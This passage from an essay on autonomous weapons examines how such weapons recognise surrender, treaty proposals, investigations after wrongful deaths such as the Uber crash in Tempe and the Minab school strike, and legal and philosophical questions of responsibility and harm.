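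Suppose one soldier in 100 surrenders each hour. The chance that a given soldier surrenders during the missile's flight is about 1 in 18,000. If the drone finds him at the end of its two hours, the chance that he has surrendered since launch is about 1 in 50, or 360 times as high. Sparrow notes that the risk doesn't grow in proportion to time, because captors eventually take prisoners away. If patrols collected everyone within half an hour of surrendering, only about 1 in 200 of the men still there would have surrendered.

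The difference is just as large for civilians. Someone running at five metres per second covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, so the missile's crew can check for people on foot by looking within 100 metres of the tanks. Someone walking at five kilometres per hour covers ten kilometres in two hours, so the drone's user would need to know about everyone within ten kilometres of the search area, and about vehicles much farther away.

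When a weapon is tightly restricted, Sparrow thinks the user can do the checking. He compares it to a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a war crime. Forty minutes is 120 times as long as the missile's flight, so a short delay can't be the only reason such an attack is acceptable. It also matters that somebody looked at this particular ship before firing.

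Sparrow has two objections to letting a weapon operate long after launch, even if its user takes responsibility for a known, small risk of killing someone who has surrendered. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person about to die. An estimate made before launch wouldn't fulfil that duty, because nobody checked whether that person had surrendered. Second, using such a weapon may deny quarter, if the rule against doing so requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender as well as forbidding them to refuse surrender deliberately. Sparrow remains undecided, because he can imagine accepting a low enough risk but still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later, whether or not the target has surrendered.

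His first objection may also count against ordinary artillery fire. Crews shell trenches without checking on each man inside, and few people think this breaks a duty to each of them. But the crews usually have recent information about the trench, while the drone's user may be relying on what he knew two hours ago. An army could limit this delay by making the drone land unless someone who has seen the current situation renews its permission every ten minutes. This would take only brief radio contact, though jamming could still end the mission.

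### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, because it thinks tighter limits on their use would not be enough.

The ICRC's legal argument, first published in October 2025, starts from the principle that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because no human has to take part after activation, the user must make that judgement beforehand for every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area, for as long as it is active. The user can do this only if the possible targets are likely to keep the same legal status until the strike. An enemy warship will probably still be a lawful target in two hours, but a soldier may be wounded or surrender within seconds, and the weapon may not recognise either. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous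 weapons used against people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law.

The ICRC warns that using swarms could amount to denying quarter, because a commander who releases a swarm that can't recognise surrender can expect it to strike people already out of the fight.

The argument depends more on how poorly weapons recognise surrender than on how quickly a person's status can change. If a weapon could recognise surrender as well as a careful soldier, its user could reasonably judge when activating it that it would spare people who gave up. Small classifiers on drones are far from that standard today, and states can amend a treaty if the technology improves.

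The history of landmines supports the ICRC's position. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states decided these rules were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person sets off. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC adds that bans have worked best when states agreed on them before anyone fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. The Kargu-2's maker has already advertised software that can respond to people, so states may not have much time left to agree on a ban before such weapons are fielded.

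The ban would leave two large gaps. People inside military vehicles would still be at risk, because the weapon would be targeting the vehicle. The ban also wouldn't cover software that proposes targets to a person. The ban would not have saved anyone at Uruzgan, Barisha or Shejaiya, where people chose the targets.

### The case for judging each use

Wood complains that critics confuse autonomous weapons with particular ways of deploying them. He notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the usual definition covers radar-homing missiles and some anti-tank weapons, so anyone who condemns autonomous weapons as such has to condemn these too.

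Wood includes Sparrow among the confused, which seems unfair, because Sparrow accepts that attacks on aircraft in flight or submerged submarines could be ethical. He thinks the most promising solution is to restrict the weapons to suitable kinds of warfare. Wood's complaint is also a weak objection to the ICRC's proposal, which would ban attacks on one kind of target and would not ban radar-homing missiles.

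Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful whatever the target, while a rifle is lawful even though someone can use it unlawfully to shoot a prisoner. They put most autonomous weapons in the same category as the rifle, and compare them to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at cities in 1991. Those attacks were unlawful, but Iraq could have lawfully fired the same missiles at troops in open desert. In their view, a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if its intended use never allows it to be aimed at lawful targets alone. They accept that an anti-personnel weapon meant for cities would fail this test if it couldn't tell civilians from fighters.

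They also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The law already forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve as much with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. Sometimes the autonomous weapon may be the less harmful one, and a ban would then force the attacker to use a cruder weapon. This is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but using it to defend weapons that target people requires evidence that those weapons do less harm than soldiers, and no systematic comparison exists.

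More basically, their desert example overlooks soldiers who surrender, who are also protected. They write that a weapon unable to distinguish protected people from lawful targets could be used in a desert without endangering the protected people, but it could attack soldiers surrendering there. Clearing an area of civilians is enough only if something else, such as close human control, protects those soldiers.

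Both sides agree that every strike must comply with the law. They disagree about whether to trust commanders to judge each use or have states ban some uses in advance. With present software, banning long searches for people looks safer, because a commander who authorised one would have to predict the behaviour of people he has never seen.

### Weapon reviews and the American directive

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on building legal rules into automated systems, describes this as a duty to review each new weapon before using it. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the review if a software change affects how the weapon selects or strikes targets.

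A state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The review also covers only the weapon's normal or expected use. For example, lawyers may approve a drone for attacking tanks in open country, and a commander may later send it over a town.

The United States hasn't joined the Protocol. Its main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". In November 2026 *Law at the Speed of AI* still described this as American policy. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike or ban weapons that target people. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

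The 2012 version, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, also required a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. That rule is useful, but it still allows a weapon to search for two hours if its commander intends that.

In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to those definitions. The Pentagon has meanwhile been reorganising. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that the defence secretary wants to make autonomous warfare the responsibility of a twelfth combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for the work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command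 doesn't by itself change the directive, but someone will probably have to decide what "appropriate" human judgement is for more weapons.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The conference that ended on 21 November 2026 told the convention's expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted.

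The legal news site Jurist reported what the main participants wanted:

| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | No new treaty, because existing law already covers these weapons |
| ICRC | An immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

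Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft text grew weaker. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

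The experts can still draft a ban on targeting people, since the new wording doesn't forbid it. But Russia or the United States could block it at the end, and until then armies have only existing law and their own policies to follow.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, but the ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in mine victims.

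## Finding out what happened after a death, and who answers for it

Whatever limits states agree on, armies will sometimes kill people they should have spared, and somebody then has to find out how. When software took part, investigators have more to reconstruct than after an ordinary shooting. A sensible order is:

1. Establish who the person was and what he did in his last minutes.
2. Secure the original video, sensor data and logs, including those from other aircraft nearby.
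3. Recover the software version, target profile and confidence threshold in use at the time.
4. Reconstruct what the reviewer had on the screen, for how long, and what else he was doing.
5. Find out who already knew that the system made this kind of error.

An investigation should first establish who the victim was, because the software's label is what is in dispute. Relatives, employers, survivors and the site can supply evidence that the software never had. At Barisha, American investigators rejected the claim that the dead men were civilians, apparently without speaking to the survivor.

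Somebody has to secure the data within hours. An attack drone usually destroys its own memory along with the target, so anything it hasn't transmitted is lost. Video needs a good radio link, but a drone could send a record of how its software labeled what it saw over a very poor one, though not through complete jamming. At 20 frames a second and about 50 bytes for each frame's bounding box, label and confidence score, that record comes to one kilobyte a second.

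Armies update software often, so the version that misread a man may be gone a week later. Engineers who have both the software and the sensor data can replay the attack and change one thing at a time, such as the score at which the weapon treats a gesture as surrender. They also need the compressed frames that the reviewer saw, because the drone's own copy may be much sharper and would make him look careless for missing details he couldn't see.

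### The Uber crash in Tempe

A road accident shows how much good logs can establish. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified Herzberg:

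| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
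| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but after each new label the software treated her as something that had just appeared. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

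A weapon with the same flaw would be bad at recognizing surrender, because surrender is a sequence of movements. If a man's label changes from "crouching" to "unknown" to "standing" while he drops his rifle and gets up, the software never has the whole sequence to classify.

A camera inside the car recorded the operator, Vasquez, looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and kept looking down for five seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had registered no touches, and her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.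 The footage couldn't show what she was looking at because that spot was outside the camera's view.

The road video was misleading too. It shows Herzberg for only about two seconds, but a police officer who drove the same car slowly towards a stand-in, in the same light, could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

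Before the crash, Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers during tests. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no sign that it had ever checked Vasquez's video. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the margin is large.

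The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reported. The prosecutor's office gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

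Vasquez did fail at her job, but her lawyer had a point when he told the judge that, with a single employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

### What armies keep back

The US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the companies it investigates and publishes what it finds. It doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which presumably makes witnesses more willing to talk. Armies mostly investigate themselves, and they usually withhold the unedited video, the rules of engagement, the intelligence on the target and any account of what the software did. They sometimes disclose more, as when US Central Command released about 3,000 redacted pages after an American gunship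 destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people.

The Pentagon has released nothing comparable about the school in Minab, Iran, where an American strike on 28 February 2026 killed a reported 175 civilians. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. In October, members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026) that the Pentagon had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released the findings. A week later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them.

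Leaks have supplied some of the missing information, but they conflict. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that officials had ignored warnings, displayed on the targeting platform, to re-verify old intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said some staff had expected the Maven software to flag the stale data and that it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. Either people dismissed a warning or they relied on one that never came, and perhaps both happened at different stages. A log of what was on the analysts' screens would show which happened.

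Some of this secrecy is justified, because an army that published its threshold for recognising surrender would teach its enemies how to fake one. The army could still show everything to cleared inspectors outside the chain of command, and tell the public whether software chose the target, flagged it or only supplied the picture. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) goes further and proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system in similar missions until an independent review is done. This trigger seems too narrow, because it would not cover repeated killings of surrendering soldiers.

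Investigations also depend on staff, and the October letter says Central Command's team for preventing and studying civilian harm has shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time person.

### Mistake, negligence, recklessness and intent

Once the facts are established, courts consider what each person knew. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic had his troops burn much of northern Norway and drive out its people, fearing a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this in 1948 because it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". The Rendulic rule against judging by hindsight comes from this case.

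Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) explains that the Rendulic Rule excuses an error only if it is both honest and objectively reasonable, and that attackers act unreasonably if they fail to check the information they have. Rendulic himself may not have met this standard. The historians whose work the paper describes think he regarded wholesale destruction as a distraction from his retreat, and that the order came from Hitler for political reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues similarly about Minab, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

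For a man who raises his hands and dies anyway, the possibilities are roughly these:

| State of mind | What happened | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Smoke hid his hands until the last second | No breach |
| Negligence | The reviewer could have seen the hands but was reading messages | A breach of Article 41, but usually not a war crime |
| Recklessness | The commander knew the weapon often missed surrenders and sent it over men who were giving up | Courts differ |
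| Intent | The reviewer saw the surrender and let the weapon strike | A war crime |

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking a person whose surrender the attacker should have noticed. But the Protocol makes the attack a *grave breach*, which states must prosecute, only if the attacker knew the person was out of the fight. A soldier who carelessly misses a surrender can therefore break the rule without committing that crime, though national military law can still punish him for negligent homicide or dereliction of duty. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the American military accepted that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16 of them. It brought no war crimes charges because it said they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital.

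In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones. Recklessness is generally not enough under the International Criminal Court's statute, which requires that the accused mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court has read this knowledge requirement as something close to certainty. The statute also excuses a mistake of fact if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The Lieber Institute essay argues that the court should accept only reasonable mistakes, since otherwise a commander could protect himself by not checking the facts.

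### Orders and commanders

Obeying orders is no defence to a war crime. In an ICRC training lesson, the test is whether the soldier knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made the order unlawful. The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic said much the same in its judgment, which the ICRC reprints. A reviewer who sees only a box marked "armed" may honestly not know the circumstances that make an order unlawful.

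Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes they didn't order. According to the judgment in ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, the United States charged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita with having "unlawfully disregarded" his duty to control his troops in the Philippines. It hanged him in 1946. Under the modern rule, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his control were committing crimes and didn't do what he reasonably could to prevent or punish them.

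Command responsibility is hard to apply to drones because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't commit one without a state of mind. If a reviewer deliberately let drones kill surrendering men, his commander might be responsible for that crime. Otherwise, a commander is responsible for his own decision to launch.

### One death, five possible culprits

In a hypothetical case, a drone searches for enemy soldiers and strikes without needing approval, though a reviewer watching the video can abort. In testing, its makers staged 300 surrenders, and the drone missed 15 (5 per cent). The manual says only that the drone "recognises surrender", and nobody told the commander the failure rate. In a trench below the drone, a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands six seconds before impact. The software doesn't register the surrender, the reviewer doesn't abort, and the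 soldier is killed.

No treaty forbids a maker from selling a weapon that fails to recognise one surrender in 20, but a maker that hides that failure rate is seriously at fault. The International Criminal Court can't try companies, and to convict an engineer of assisting a war crime, prosecutors would generally have to prove that he meant to help it happen. American courts would probably reject a lawsuit too. In *Boyle* (1988) the Supreme Court protected contractors who build to government specifications, provided they warn the government of dangers they know about, so a maker that concealed the failure rate would lose that defence. But when relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the makers of the Vincennes' Aegis system, an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars such claims arising from combat. The government could still pursue the maker for selling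 the weapon under false pretences.

Suppose the army's own tester staged 20 surrenders and saw no failure. A drone that misses 5 per cent of surrenders has a 36 per cent chance of passing that test (0.95²⁰), so the tester was careless to certify it on that basis. If he ran enough trials and reported the miss rate, but the summary left it out, the fault lies with whoever wrote the summary.

The commander was honest, so the issue is whether he was reasonable. He can't be expected to run trials, but he must have realised that no recognition software is perfect, and he could have asked how often this one fails in a single message. The figure was reasonably available to him if the purchasing office would have answered within the hour, but not if the maker had hidden it from everybody. Sending the drone over men who had already been calling out to surrender would also be careless, whatever the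 miss rate. On the bare facts, he looks negligent at most.

If he had known the figure, the case would be harder. If his drones were likely to meet 100 surrendering soldiers, the chance of killing at least one was over 99 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), although the chance for any particular man was only 5 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that he knew somebody would die this way. The defence would answer that the crime requires knowing that the person under attack has surrendered, and nobody knew that this man had. I know of no court that has settled this.

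If seeing the hands and turning the drone away takes 3.5 seconds, the reviewer had 2.5 seconds to spare. If the hands were clearly visible on his screen and he had only one drone to watch, he should have aborted, even though automation bias makes it easy to trust the software when it gives no alert. If he was watching four drones, or the hands were only two pixels wide, his mistake was reasonable. Investigators can tell which only from the logs. Without them, an army that wants someone to blame is likely to blame him, as Arizona blamed Vasquez.

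A state can't excuse itself by saying its commander didn't know what its purchasing office knew, because international law attributes the conduct of both to the state. Something similar seems to have happened before Minab. According to Erfan's summary, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. In the invented case, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions, and perhaps its duty to review the weapon, even if nobody working for it committed a crime. Its best defence is that the maker deceived everyone and that the state's own testing was thorough.

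### Compensation

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state that breaks these rules must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. But the claim normally belongs to the victim's government, not the family. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting liability. Individuals who sue tend to lose. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that relatives of Afghans killed in a 2009 strike ordered by a German colonel couldn't claim damages under German state liability law.

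Armies also make voluntary condolence payments, which can be small, without admitting fault. These schemes are generally for civilians, so the family of the soldier in the trench would probably get nothing, even if killing him was unlawful because someone should have seen that he was surrendering.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even a complete investigation may find nobody responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, and that they control a thing only if they can predict how it will behave. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a machine that learns acquires rules that nobody wrote and may keep changing them in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible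 for some of the harm they do.

Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), using an example close to the invented case. An aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't foresee the decision and may have warned of the risk, or the commander, who didn't make the decision. Punishing the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. He believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

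Both arguments rest on unpredictability, but the drone over the trench is unpredictable only in one sense. Its makers knew roughly how many men it would kill, though nobody could say which ones, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. That is enough knowledge to make someone responsible for acting on it. People failed to pass the figure on, and there is no gap in responsibility for that failure.

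A responsibility gap is more plausible when everyone behaves well. Suppose the software misses 0.1 per cent of surrenders, the commander knows this and picks a suitable place to use it, and the reviewer is alert but can't see a surrendering man's raised hands through smoke. Nobody deserves blame for his death. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to the small failure rates that engineers accept in other technology, where a death can be a misfortune without being a crime. That answers the charge of unfairness, but it won't satisfy someone who agrees with Sparrow that we owe it to the dead man to hold someone responsible.

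### Three ways to close it

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that a drone isn't an agent and only "executes processes", like a shell in flight, so the person who launched it must be responsible for any breach. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill all of them, while a drone would kill three to five by mistaking them for armed men. Wood holds that the commander directs either weapon at the headquarters, and may even have a duty to choose the drone.

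This works when the commander knows what errors the weapon makes, as Wood's commander does. When he doesn't, tracing the death back to the launch identifies the person who caused it, who may not deserve the blame. In the trench case, that person is the least informed in the chain.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke would divide responsibility among the people who set the conditions for the weapon's use. This approach fits the trench case best, with most of the blame going to whoever withheld the miss rate. In practice, if five people each bear a fifth of the blame, they may all escape punishment, or the court may convict only the one nearest the controls.

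A third proposal, from Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), is that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. The greatest benefit may be that a general would certainly ask about the miss rate before signing. But criminal courts don't convict people without a guilty mind just because they volunteered, so a general could be dismissed but not imprisoned for the promise alone.

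### Paying without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should answer for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. She favoured strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. There is a precedent in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed under that treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

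Such a rule would also give armies a reason to improve their weapons, though perhaps a weak one. In the earlier example, an army whose weapons had a 5 per cent miss rate killed ten surrendering people in 10,000 engagements. At $500,000 per death, the army would pay $5 million, or $500 per engagement. Cutting the miss rate to 1 per cent would save $400 per engagement, which is less than many munitions cost. Payments would have to be much larger to change what armies buy, and a rich state might treat them as a running expense.

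States that refuse binding rules on these weapons are also unlikely to accept automatic liability for deaths the weapons cause. Even with automatic liability, a family would have to show that the state's weapon killed their relative and that his hands were up, which they can't do if the army keeps the video. A treaty could address this by presuming the state liable whenever it withholds the video or logs.

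## How grave a wrong these killings are

A killing can wrong its victim even when nobody deserves the blame that courts look to assign. The severity of the outcome is a separate matter, since even a careful attack may kill a family.

### Wronged, with nobody to blame

When a careful attacker's weapon fails to detect a surrendering man's raised hands through smoke and kills him, his family can reasonably expect an explanation and an apology, and probably money. Nobody would owe them anything if lightning had killed him, but people built and launched this weapon, and he had a right not to be attacked.

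The philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) gives an everyday example in *Risky Killing*. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building after a check finds no sign of life, though there is still a 1 per cent chance that someone is inside. Bruce is trapped inside through no fault of his own, and dies. Allie may have acted reasonably on what she knew, but she still wronged Bruce by violating his right to life.

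Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* puts this differently, using Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is sometimes permissible, and violating it, which never is. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right. On this view, the attack through smoke might only infringe the surrendering man's right, in which case it would not be unjust. Much of the disagreement is about wording, since Simpson and Müller accept that the victim had a claim and that someone may owe compensation without deserving blame. Their example is a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate.

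| Case | Does anyone wrong the man? | Is anyone to blame? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning kills a man who has surrendered | No | No | 1 |
| A careful attack through smoke kills him | Yes | No | 1 |
| A commander sends a weapon he knows ignores surrender, and it kills him | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The same weapon jams | Perhaps, by risking his life | Yes | 0 |

Philosophers disagree about whether a fighter has this right before he surrenders. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) describes the two main camps. Michael Walzer holds that soldiers who obey the rules may attack enemy soldiers, whatever their own side's aims. Jeff McMahan leads the revisionists, who think that soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion have usually done nothing to lose their right to life. If the revisionists are right, an invader wrongs a defender by shooting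 him as he retreats, even though the law allows it. But both camps can agree that it is wrong to kill a man who has his hands up, because even if he fought for the aggressor, he has stopped, and killing him no longer prevents anything.

### The headquarters

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood imagines an attacker who knows beforehand that his weapon will misread civilians. The target is a headquarters in a city, next to an office block where a few dozen people work during the day. Five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside the headquarters. The headquarters is so important that killing up to 20 civilians to destroy it would be proportionate.

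The bomb would kill everyone in the building and might harm people next door. The drone, which carries a gun, recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. It would kill every soldier, but only the three to five civilians whose mops or telephones it mistakes for guns.

Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to choose means that minimise harm to civilians, so an attacker who is going to strike the headquarters must send the drone.

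The bomb's civilian victims die because they are near a target, while the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots him. This looks like making civilians the object of attack, which the law forbids. Wood replies that the attacker aims to destroy the headquarters with either weapon and foresees civilian deaths with both. A bomb can't distinguish cleaners from officers at all, and the drone can't break the rule itself because, in his view, it isn't an agent.

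A stronger point, which Wood makes only in passing, is that the bomb would have killed the drone's victims anyway. Suppose eight civilians are inside and the drone kills four. The cleaner with the mop may have a 90 per cent chance of dying and a cook with empty hands almost none, but the bomb would certainly kill both, so the cleaner himself would choose the drone. If the drone were forbidden because of his right not to be singled out, the bomb would kill him.

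However, this argument works only where the attacker could lawfully have killed everyone the drone might shoot. An attacker may not bomb a street full of shoppers to kill one fighter, so the comparison with a bomb doesn't justify shooting a shopkeeper who runs down that street. The argument also fails if a raid by soldiers would kill only one civilian, or if the attack can wait until the cleaners go home.

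Wood's reply about intention is less convincing. If an officer told his squad to shoot anyone holding a long-handled object, knowing that cleaners hold them, few people would call a cleaner's death an accident. The officer would not want civilians to die, but he would have ordered his men to shoot particular people on evidence he knew was poor, despite the presumption that they were civilians. An attacker who sends a drone with the same rule does much the same. A predictable misidentification is closer to an attack on civilians than to an accident when the evidence is weak and the attacker had a better option.

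Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier in the building, including any officer with his hands up, because it recognises combat dress. The bomb would give nobody time to surrender. The drone therefore leaves a surrendering officer no worse off than the bomb would. But the drone may break Article 41, which the bomb would not, and a count of deaths doesn't show that difference.

### Lives saved and lives shifted

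Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should prefer any machine that kills fewer people than soldiers would. Sparrow objects in *Robots and Respect* that nobody could justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other troops kill three. He is right about such killings, but many misreadings are neither deliberate nor negligent. If every available method makes some unavoidable mistakes, someone who chooses the one that makes the fewest is hardly excusing carelessness.

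Sparrow also rejects appeals to what civilians want. People in a war zone may well prefer drones to frightened, badly trained soldiers, but he regards their consent as coerced because the army is threatening them with one or the other. An army that already has a good reason to attack can still use their preference to choose a weapon, but the preference isn't itself a good reason to attack.

Harm to an army's own soldiers also matters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, under which commanders should not expose soldiers to dangers that achieve nothing. On this argument, armies fighting a just war have a duty to use autonomous weapons if those weapons match human-controlled ones at sparing civilians and people who surrender, and at keeping harm proportionate. The conclusion follows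 fairly easily from the premise, but no public test shows that autonomous weapons match human-controlled ones in these ways on a crowded street.

Suppose instead that a patrol would lose two soldiers and mistakenly kill three civilians, while drones would lose no soldiers but mistakenly kill four civilians. The patrol would cause five deaths and the drones four, so anyone who counts lives equally would prefer the drones.

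McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues against shifting risk onto civilians in this way. NATO shifted risk similarly over Kosovo in 1999, when its pilots flew too high for Serbian guns to reach them. No NATO troops died in the fighting, but more civilians died than would have if the pilots had flown lower.

The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin had defended such choices by arguing that a state owes more to its own citizens, including soldiers, than to people outside its control. McMahan replies with the example of a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to protect him doesn't give him permission to hurt them, and a state's duty to its soldiers likewise can't give them permission to kill additional civilians. If defending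 the country requires more sacrifice than the state may demand of its own people, he argues, the state can't demand the rest from foreigners.

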